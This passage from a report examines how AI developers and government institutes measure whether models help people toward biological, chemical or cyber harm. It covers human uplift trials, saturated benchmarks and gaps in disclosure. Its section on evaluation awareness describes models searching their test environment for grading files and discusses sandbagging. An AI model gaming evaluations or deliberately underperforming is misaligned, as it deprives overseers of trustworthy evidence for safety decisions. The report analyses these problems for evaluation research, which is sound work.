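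Amazon also compared the experts' estimates of success with the outcomes of real plots. The experts gave model-assisted radiological plans an average 21% chance of causing mass casualties, far above the study's 2% cut-off. However, that cut-off came from only 42 past plots, one of which caused 50 casualties and none of which caused 100. The experts were also judging plans on paper, while most real attempts failed for practical reasons that a grader may not foresee.

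The paper's headcounts are also inconsistent. It lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, a total of 78, but its conclusion gives 67, probably because the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were mostly the same people. Counting them once gives 12 chemical, 12 biological, 11 radiological and nuclear, and 32 operational experts, or 67 in total. The group sizes add up to 531 participants instead of 527, and the paper does not explain the difference. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the findings.

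Even with these problems, Amazon's study is much more informative than a trial with nine people per group. It still tested only planning.

### Decisions about the strongest models of 2026

In its system cards, Anthropic now uses CB-1 for its lower weapons threshold and CB-2 for the higher one, which concerns new types of weapons. It has treated its strongest 2026 models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the harder question has been whether they have reached CB-2.

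Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, had not crossed the higher of the two thresholds, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the less powerful Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop the weapons the thresholds cover.

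Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the novel weapons threshold (CB-2) since the previous report in February. The update makes decisions from different months harder to compare, because two models on the same side of CB-2 may not have been judged by the same criteria.

In September, Anthropic decided, again with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. Human evidence seems to have been crucial, though it came more from red-teaming than from controlled trials. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, most of the case rested on the model's failures when experts and non-experts probed it, such as its lack of expert-level ideas and good strategic judgement.

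MCNAIR found that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. These are small groups for ruling out dangerous abilities. If only one expert in three would discover a model's most dangerous abilities, a group of three would miss them about 30% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔).

Later the same month, Anthropic used the Mythos 5.1 decision as a reference point for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the older model below CB-2. This comparison is a sensible way to save time, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier decision and could miss a series of small improvements that add up to a large one. Anthropic warned of this danger in 2025, when it wrote that a biology test with no clear passing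 score could have a "frog-boiling effect".

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

OpenAI has also continued to make precautionary decisions. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that the company was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest and cheapest, as High capability in biology and chemistry. This wording lets OpenAI require strong safeguards without claiming that each model would meaningfully help a novice.

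### Do trials still matter once safeguards are on?

There is a good argument that human trials matter less once safeguards are in place, because a test is most useful when its result could change a decision. After Anthropic had protected Claude Opus 4, a trial showing large uplift would have justified safeguards the company already had. A trial showing small uplift would have had to be very convincing before the company removed them. Human trials are also slow, so it might make sense to spend the effort on improving safeguards instead.

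When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it did not consider the model "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so its policy did not require new evaluations. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the company chose to run only automated tests.

Anthropic continued to run human trials but moved some of them to the next threshold. For Claude Opus 4.5, it ran a virology trial aimed at ASL-4, the level above the safeguards already in place. Anthropic reports that its February 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 included a trial on creative biology, and that Claude Mythos Preview had two uplift trials in April. These trials suggest that human evidence was still needed despite the precautions. A company that adds safeguards at one threshold still has to decide about the next one, where the safeguards may be much more expensive.

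Safeguards also need testing on people. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a public challenge in which hundreds of people tried to get past an earlier version of its classifiers. Very few found a method that worked on all the questions. The company also ran a small uplift study of how much a model still helped people who had got past its protections, and the results suggested that the model became significantly less useful. This uplift trial measured how well the safeguards worked, which a benchmark of the unprotected model could not have done.

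Another reason to measure uplift is that safeguards can obstruct legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because it was stopping too much legitimate work. It continued to block more sensitive areas such as virology. How strict the filters should be depends on how much the blocked answers would help a malicious user. Strict filters mostly inconvenience students and scientists if that help is very small, but even a few missed requests could be dangerous if it is large. A company that knows only that it cannot rule out uplift has little basis for deciding how strict its filters should be.

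Anthropic's newest models make the choice between human trials and automated tests more important. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical researchers can apply for access to Mythos. Better estimates of uplift would help Anthropic decide how carefully to vet applicants.

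Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap lasted about eleven months, from May 2025, when the company introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, to April 2026.

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of weapons because of the gap, though to no higher than "low". The company also rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, according to a news report carried by Webull. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. The danger from such a gap depends on what people could do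 with the unprotected model, and Anthropic's small planning trial and the ambiguous laboratory results give only a rough idea of that.

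## How do government evaluation institutes use human trials?

Britain's AI Security Institute runs human uplift trials alongside automated tests and expert probing, but it publishes few details of its trials in biology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), appears to use only tests of the model itself in the evaluations it publishes. AI companies do not have to act on either body's findings.

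### Britain's biology trials

The UK government set up UK AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 advanced AI models. When UK AISI released its first public overview in December 2025, it explained that it had previously shared its results mostly within government and with AI companies.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives one numerical result from a biological uplift trial. Non-experts wrote a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure, some with frontier AI models and others with only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The whole interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

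This does not mean that people with AI succeeded 4.7 times as often. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a 20% success rate gives odds of 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a success rate of 1.175/2.175, or 54%. The institute did not publish either group's success rate, and the uplift in percentage points depends heavily on how well the internet group did:

| Internet group's success rate (assumed) | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | Uplift |
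|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points |
| 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| 20% | 54% | 34 points |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |

The published figure is consistent with an uplift of 3.5 points, which a company could reasonably call immaterial, and with one of 34 points, which it could reasonably call material. The institute also did not give the number of participants.

The trial measured how well participants wrote protocols, not how well they did laboratory work. The institute marks AI-written protocols out of ten and counts those scoring five or more as feasible, and it presumably judged the participants' protocols in a similar way. It also checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to see whether the scores were meaningful.

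UK AISI has also run wet-lab studies, but has published even less about them. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no result for a comparison group, so outsiders can't calculate the uplift. The link between use and success is also ambiguous, because the additional advice may have helped people succeed, or more persistent people may have both asked more questions and done better work.

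The institute planned to release more of its laboratory results later, but no newer biological trial appears to be public. According to UK AISI's 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, the chemical and biological team includes behavioural scientists, virologists and machine learning researchers, and expects to expand its research greatly over the following year. The advertisement also mentions wet-lab work with outside partners, but this work is meant to check the predictions of specialised biological models rather than observe how novices use a chatbot.

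The institute is more open about less dangerous subjects. For example, it links to a full paper on its political persuasion studies. Withholding the details of a virology task is sensible, but publishing the number of participants and the success rates would probably not help an attacker much.

### How trials fit with automated tests

Human trials are a small part of the institute's work, which also includes automatically graded questions, long written tasks, simulated environments for AI agents and expert red-teaming. Its chemistry and biology question sets have more than 280 questions each. It normally runs every task ten times on each model, which would be impractical with human trials.

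In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe how the institute tried to build an automated substitute for its human trials. They call human uplift studies the "gold standard" for measuring how helpful a model is. The institute had already run several, but found them too slow and expensive to use on every new model.

In the substitute, a model writes full instructions for a scientific task that would take an expert several hours to plan. A second AI system marks the answer ten times against an expert-written rubric, and the median mark is the final score. In one harmless example, models had to explain how to genetically modify a petunia to resist a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. The automated marker rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible.

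Experts then re-marked a small sample of the answers that the automated marker had judged feasible, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. A common problem was that the automated marker accepted vague answers where the rubric required a specific component to be named. The missing detail may not have mattered much in practice, so a lower score does not necessarily mean the instructions would have failed. The re-marking does show that an automated score can depend on how strictly the software applies the rubric.

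Pencharz and colleagues expected these tasks to be a good proxy for trials in which people submit written plans, but were unsure whether the same was true for laboratory work. A person in a laboratory has to work out why an experiment failed and try again, which a written plan does not test. The researchers planned to make the tasks more realistic by using questions that people had asked during human trials. A trial could then improve the automated tests for later models, even if its result soon went out of date.

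The institute has since added picture-based tests that pose questions a novice might ask in the laboratory, such as how to read an instrument or deal with contamination. These tests are closer to real use than a knowledge quiz, although the institute still chooses the questions rather than taking them from real novices.

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes how the institute combines its methods for testing cyberattack capabilities, but omits the equivalent details for chemistry and biology. The institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests, which it could run quickly before a model's release. Teams of cybersecurity and AI specialists then probed the model to find the upper limit of its abilities, which automated tests often missed, and how little human help it needed to complete a task. The institute also planned to compare how less skilled people perform with and without AI.

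### A hacking trial with 157 people

The institute commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to run a trial with lower-skilled participants. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people and gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks.

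Most of the estimated gains in completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences in speed were not significant either.

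An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but the trial was too small to measure it precisely. If half the participants were novices, for example, each group would have had about 39 novices. With completion rates around 40%, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 22 points.

The harder attacks were even less informative because almost nobody completed them, with or without AI. That is good evidence that these models did not turn lower-skilled people into capable attackers on those tasks, but it makes smaller gains hard to compare. Results for the individual steps were more detailed. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues describe as help with "onboarding" rather than a boost throughout the attack.

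Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial is a realistic test of what people can do with safeguarded products, but it probably underestimates how much the same models would help without safeguards.

RAND published the study on May 28, 2026, about four months after the trial ended. By then, Anthropic had already tested the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The study's mostly negative result is therefore weak evidence about the models available at publication. Aguirre and colleagues still want studies of people working with AI to become a standard part of cyber assessments.

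### CAISI's published tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and took over from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. Many of its published evaluations concern Chinese models. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks that included a programming test CAISI keeps private.

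CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the most detailed recent example, describes no human participants. CAISI ran nine benchmarks of the model's abilities and separate tests of its security and safeguards. Even the red-teaming was automated, with software searching for attacks that could hijack the model.

In biology, CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gave. The model answered more of these questions than the American models did. But the test did not check whether the answers were correct, and software measured detail by searching for relevant keywords. In the bicycle wheel example, an answer could mention spokes, tension and alignment and still tell the beginner to tighten the wrong spoke. The result is useful evidence that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the American models, but it cannot show how much the model would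 help a novice.

Speed is one advantage of this approach. CAISI's assessment is dated July 8, 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. A trial like RAND's would have taken months. Because anyone can download the model, Z.ai could not have recalled the copies people already had if a later trial had found high uplift.

Practical constraints can also limit automated tests. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in 2026, they could run only selected cyber tests because of how they had to host the model. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

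CAISI may have run unpublished human trials. Its predecessor's guidance on misuse suggested that government agencies could study sensitive risks in classified settings.

### What NIST's draft guidance says about choosing tests

That guidance is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. The second draft came out in January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until March 15. The guidance is voluntary and concerns the additional risk a model creates, which is close to uplift.

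The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that cheap, easy benchmarks can make a model look dangerous when more rigorous and realistic tests would not. It also urges caution more broadly because causing serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. An attacker might also already have a better tool.

In realistic tests, developers may not be able to reproduce a real attacker's time, resources and expertise, and trying to do so may be dangerous or unethical. Some companies also lack access to specialists who understand the threat, since information about weapons is often closely guarded.

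These warnings are a reason to follow up a worrying benchmark score with a more realistic test, such as a human trial on a safe proxy task. But the draft lets organisations meet its objectives in the way they consider appropriate and proportionate to the risk, so a developer could follow it without running a human trial.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small wet-lab trial from outside CAISI. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, who had no wet-lab experience. All four researchers also worked there.

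The researchers randomly chose five of the ten participants to use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. Participants worked separately for about three days on a common, harmless task, which was to make laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Anyone who failed could try again.

| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
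|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

ChatGPT users did better on every measure, but only by one or two people. If ChatGPT made no difference, and the same four people would have finished on their first attempt whichever group they were in, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time.

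After two attempts, three of the five people without ChatGPT had finished the task, so the difference would not have been statistically significant even if all five people with ChatGPT had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI.

Experts also gave stuck participants help that an isolated attacker would not have, such as help writing another prompt. This let the researchers observe more of the later steps, but it probably raised the success rates and may have hidden some of ChatGPT's effect.

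Watching people work revealed problems that a benchmark of biological knowledge could easily miss. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which repeatedly told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Many also found the interface distracting. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid these problems, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

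Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should focus on how AI changes people's behaviour, and that direct observation is as important as numerical results. They consider tests of statistical significance unsuitable because people's abilities and motivations vary too much and success is hard to measure. Detailed observation could also suggest new safeguards, such as having a model refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

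The Los Alamos researchers are right about the value of observation, but their case against significance testing is weaker. Medical researchers also study people who vary greatly, and they handle this with random assignment and larger groups. Britain's protocol-writing trial found a clear difference between people with and without AI. The Los Alamos researchers also argue that nobody currently uses uplift studies for yes-or-no decisions, but companies make such decisions when they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. For that, they need to know how large the uplift is as well as how it happens.

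The researchers want larger studies. They suggest at least 100 participants who use AI if a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, so that the study might catch a kind of uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. With 100 participants, the study would still have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it.

Since each study could take weeks or months, one proposal is to run one or more large trials, identify where AI helps, and turn those moments into automated benchmarks. The British institute similarly plans to reuse questions from its trials.

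### How the institutes compare with the companies

| | UK institute | CAISI | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Government body | Government body | Each company tests its own product |
| Access | Sometimes before release; often cannot fine-tune the model | Some American models with certain safeguards off; Chinese models after release | Full access before release |
| Time | Months for a human trial | About three weeks for GLM-5.2 | Depends largely on the release schedule |
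| Published results | Often combined, with models unnamed | Named models and scores | Named models, selected results and reasons |
| Effect | Advice to governments and companies | Information for government and the public | The company decides on release and safeguards |

The British institute has no product to sell, but its independence is limited because companies grant it access to their models. It describes itself as an "independent technical partner" to them. It may underestimate what a model can do, because it often cannot fine-tune the model and does not always build special software to maximize its performance.

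The institute assesses models against companies' own risk thresholds, so its findings could influence a threshold decision. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether they did, because the institute's overview does not name the models it tested. For instance, they cannot check whether companies had judged the models in its protocol-writing trial to be below their thresholds. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 was less independent, but Anthropic named the model and published the group sizes, scores and cut-offs.

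Government institutes can run long trials more easily than companies can, because they do not have to finish before a product launch. They can also test models from several companies on the same task, as RAND did. Their trials are therefore most useful for learning how people use AI and for checking automated tests, and less useful for deciding whether to release the next model.

CAISI's tests may more directly affect which models federal agencies buy, though they cannot stop a release. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation in federal procurement.

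The European Union's AI Office has stronger formal powers because the AI Act allows it to evaluate general-purpose models. It does not appear to have published any human uplift trials.

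## What can benchmarks and expert red-teaming show, and what do they miss?

Automated biology benchmarks are fast and easy to repeat, but they can rarely rule out danger because the strongest models now outscore human experts on nearly all of them. Expert red-teaming can uncover dangerous help that a benchmark would miss, but it cannot show how much a typical user would gain from the model.

### How a biology benchmark works

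SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures practical laboratory knowledge, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include images. The test covers methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses but leaves out clearly hazardous material.

Each question comes with four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that anyone can download.

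VCT score = questions with exactly the right statements selected ÷ all questions

For example, a question about bicycle repair might describe a wheel that still wobbles after an hour's work and list five possible explanations, two of them correct. A model that picked both correct explanations and one wrong one would score zero.

If a question counts as correct only when every statement in it is judged correctly, a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. This scoring rule also makes modest differences in knowledge look large. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would score about 22% (0.74⁵), and someone who judged 88% correctly would score about 53% (0.88⁵). Those are close to the real scores of human experts and recent models.

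LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, covers a wider range of biology work. It includes multiple-choice questions about scientific papers, figures, databases and DNA sequences. One part, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can correct a faulty laboratory protocol. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the question writers changed or removed steps in published protocols. The model sees the flawed version and a hypothetical result, and has to choose the correction.

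In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique from the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider VCT much more informative about danger than LAB-Bench. FutureHouse did not design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous abilities, and a real attacker could look up the correct version of a published protocol.

The score that counts as "expert level" on a benchmark can depend on the answer format, even when the material is much the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts score 79% on ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs, whose median score was 42%, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

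Newer benchmarks give the model software tools and a task to finish. For example, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had models write code for a laboratory robot and used software to check whether the code would carry out the procedure correctly.

### How a score becomes an alarm

Companies often treat the average expert score as a threshold for concern. Anthropic considers a result on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) notable if the model reaches 22.1%, the average score of virologists answering questions in their own specialities with internet access. OpenAI sets its own indicative thresholds but does not list them in its framework.

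The expert average is a convenient reference point, but nobody has shown that danger begins there. It is also not a very cautious choice for ruling out help to novices, because a model that scores below the average expert could still teach a beginner a lot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, gives an example with a stricter cut-off, in which a model has to score below science undergraduates before the company can rule out the capability.

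Companies can also change what an alarm level means. In 2025, Anthropic treated a score above 80% on its long virology tasks as a sign that a model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic training. By September 2026, it called the same score only "notable". Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on the two tasks, and Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold. The change made little practical difference because Anthropic was already applying the safeguards for that threshold.

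Recent models score far above the experts. The figures below come from Anthropic, Reflection AI, Liu and colleagues, and SecureBio's reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert figures are approximate, and on several tests each expert answered only questions in their field.

| Benchmark | Experts | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| VCT, including images | 22.1% | Claude Mythos 5.1: 58%; GPT-5.6 Sol: about 54% |
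| VCT, text questions only | 21.1% | GLM-5.2: 56.4%; Beam: 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | GPT-5.5: 64.7%; Beam: 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 60%; Kimi K3: 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68%; Kimi K3: 47.9% |
| ABC-Bench, laboratory robot task | 20% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 100% |

GLM-5.2, Beam and Kimi K3 are available to download, so withholding a new model would not stop anyone from getting a model with this level of test performance.

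### Fast, repeatable and roughly comparable

A model can answer a few hundred questions in hours, while a human trial takes months. SecureBio ran four knowledge benchmarks, two sets of tasks with software tools and a round of manual probing during one week of access to early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Developers can also repeat a benchmark on each version of a model during training, as Anthropic did with some of its tests of Mythos 5.1, to see whether an ability is growing.

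Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks are the only tests that allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. Reflection AI, for example, ran the same biology tests three times on each of 13 models, which would be too expensive to do with volunteers.

A lead of three or four points on VCT is not good evidence that one model is more dangerous than another. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful.

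### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when better models no longer score noticeably higher, which has largely happened to LAB-Bench. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) therefore built a harder successor, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks. They dropped most of the multiple-choice answers and made models find information in whole papers or files. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of task. The harder test leaves room to measure progress again, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones.

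VCT can still measure improvement because no model is close to 100%, but its alarm level no longer separates one strong model from another. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. On SecureBio's similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference score.

Once a model has beaten every expert, no human score is an obvious basis for a higher alarm level. A company could raise the level to, say, 70%, but that number would be arbitrary without evidence that people achieve more with a model that scores 70% than with one that scores 50%.

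Benchmark saturation has pushed companies towards less formal evidence. One commentary on Anthropic's September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, argues that the tests for the company's highest thresholds have become "largely vibe checks". That is a little unfair to exercises with written scoring rules, but companies are relying less on scores and more on judgement.

### Leaked questions

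If benchmark questions and answers get into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of understanding. A model that can browse the web may also find an answer during the test. ProtocolQA is especially prone to both problems because its questions start from published protocols.

In 2025, OpenAI tested its models on 350 virology questions that SecureBio had kept private. It blocked certain websites and used a classifier to look for cheating, and people reviewed whatever the classifier flagged. For another test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), scientists wrote down protocols they had used themselves that were not available online. OpenAI kept 52 of these protocols and used three questions about each.

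Leaked test questions raise scores, so they are more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a dangerous model. For a safety test, that is usually the better mistake. But when questions are kept secret, outsiders cannot judge how relevant they are to real danger.

### Low scores can be misleading

On a different biology test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's released models scored about 0%, compared with about 20% for experts. They scored so badly because they refused to answer. The result is evidence about the models' safeguards, but not about what they know. (Other benchmarks measure safeguards on purpose, by checking that a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones.)

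Partial refusals are harder to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 8 of the other 10 right. Its score is 8% if the tester counts refusals as wrong and 80% if the tester leaves them out. Neither number is a good estimate of the model's ability, because the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. SecureBio faced this problem with Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90% of the human pathogen questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

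Anthropic ran several of its Mythos 5.1 tests on a version without safeguards to reduce refusals, but it still sometimes refused or underperformed. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched off the external filters, but the model itself still refused so many protein-design tasks that SecureBio could not draw firm conclusions about them. OpenAI later gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals.

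Poor elicitation can also result from a simple formatting error. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring software treat correct answers as missing. The company removed the dollar signs before scoring.

A rare laboratory check suggests that automated tests can underestimate a model's abilities even when it cooperates. Liu and colleagues used code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high to run a real robot through a routine DNA assembly procedure. All three attempts worked, a better success rate than in the simulated version of the task. In the laboratory, a human assistant sent error messages back to the model until the code ran, while in the simulation the model had to check its own work and did not always do so thoroughly. Three attempts at one procedure are not much evidence, but they show how a little ordinary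 human help can change the result.

### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic writes that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its argument about misaligned models.

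Something similar happened in Reflection AI's biology tests. On a DNA design task, Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched their test environment for information about the evaluation, such as files that might contain the grading rules. They found nothing useful. GLM-5.2 got a perfect score on the same task without searching and with almost no discussion of grading.

Beam and Inkling seem to have been trying to score higher. For a safety test, sandbagging (deliberately scoring low) is more worrying, because a company needs low scores to rule out a capability. Sandbagging makes those scores suspect, since a model can pretend not to know something. High scores remain believable because a model can't answer hundreds of difficult questions correctly unless it knows the answers or has already seen them.

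The possibility that a model deliberately underperforms currently matters less for Anthropic's threshold on known weapons than for its threshold on novel weapons. Anthropic's strongest models already score too high to rule out that they cross the known-weapons threshold. But its case that Mythos 5.1 falls below the novel-weapons threshold relies on the model's weaknesses, and a model hiding its best ideas could show much the same weaknesses. A human trial would not remove the problem either, since a model could deliberately give the volunteers poor advice.

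### A right answer still needs a capable user

VCT does not test whether a novice would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or manage the laboratory work. Reflection AI cautions that VCT does not directly measure whether a model improves a user's experimental performance.

A model's mistakes affect novices and experts differently, which benchmarks don't capture because they score an answer the same way regardless of who will use it. Red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes gave figures that turned out to be guesses and overstated what a design could achieve. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who did not carried them into later steps.

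Researchers have started giving benchmark questions to people as well as models, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). These tests include the user but still leave out the laboratory work.

### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological risk tests by June 2025. Four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) appeared to have published nothing about whether they ran such tests. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These shares count each test equally, so they do not measure how much each company relied on benchmarks in its decisions.

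Ho and Berg argued that most public benchmarks had saturated without making the level of danger much clearer. They also found that companies described their other tests so briefly that readers mostly had to take the results on trust. Companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, since a worrying result can lead to costly safeguards. Ho and Berg accepted that some details could help an attacker, but doubted that this explained everything the companies left out.

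The tests also barely covered the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important, such as hand skills and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of hand skills, but agree that answering them would probably take laboratory trials.

They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. These conclusions are consistent because even weak evidence of danger can justify precautions if the possible harm is large enough.

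Part of the critique is now out of date. In 2025, VCT was the only one of the three most common benchmarks that had not saturated, and laboratory trials were just beginning. The complaint about missing details has held up better.

### What companies leave out of their reports

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For example, a company should report how many questions it used, how it drew out the model's abilities, how well people did and what result would have changed its conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can share it with an independent body that vouches for it. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the company describes it honestly.

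*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no specific result that would have disproved their conclusions. For any single benchmark, the Gemini report fully or partially met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria.

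Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three.

OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score on an early version of VCT, which suggested that there had been no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format:

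| VCT format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Choose every correct statement | 35% | 44% |

Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral judges of its criteria. Companies also published the three reports before STREAM existed. But the researchers chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

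### What experts can find

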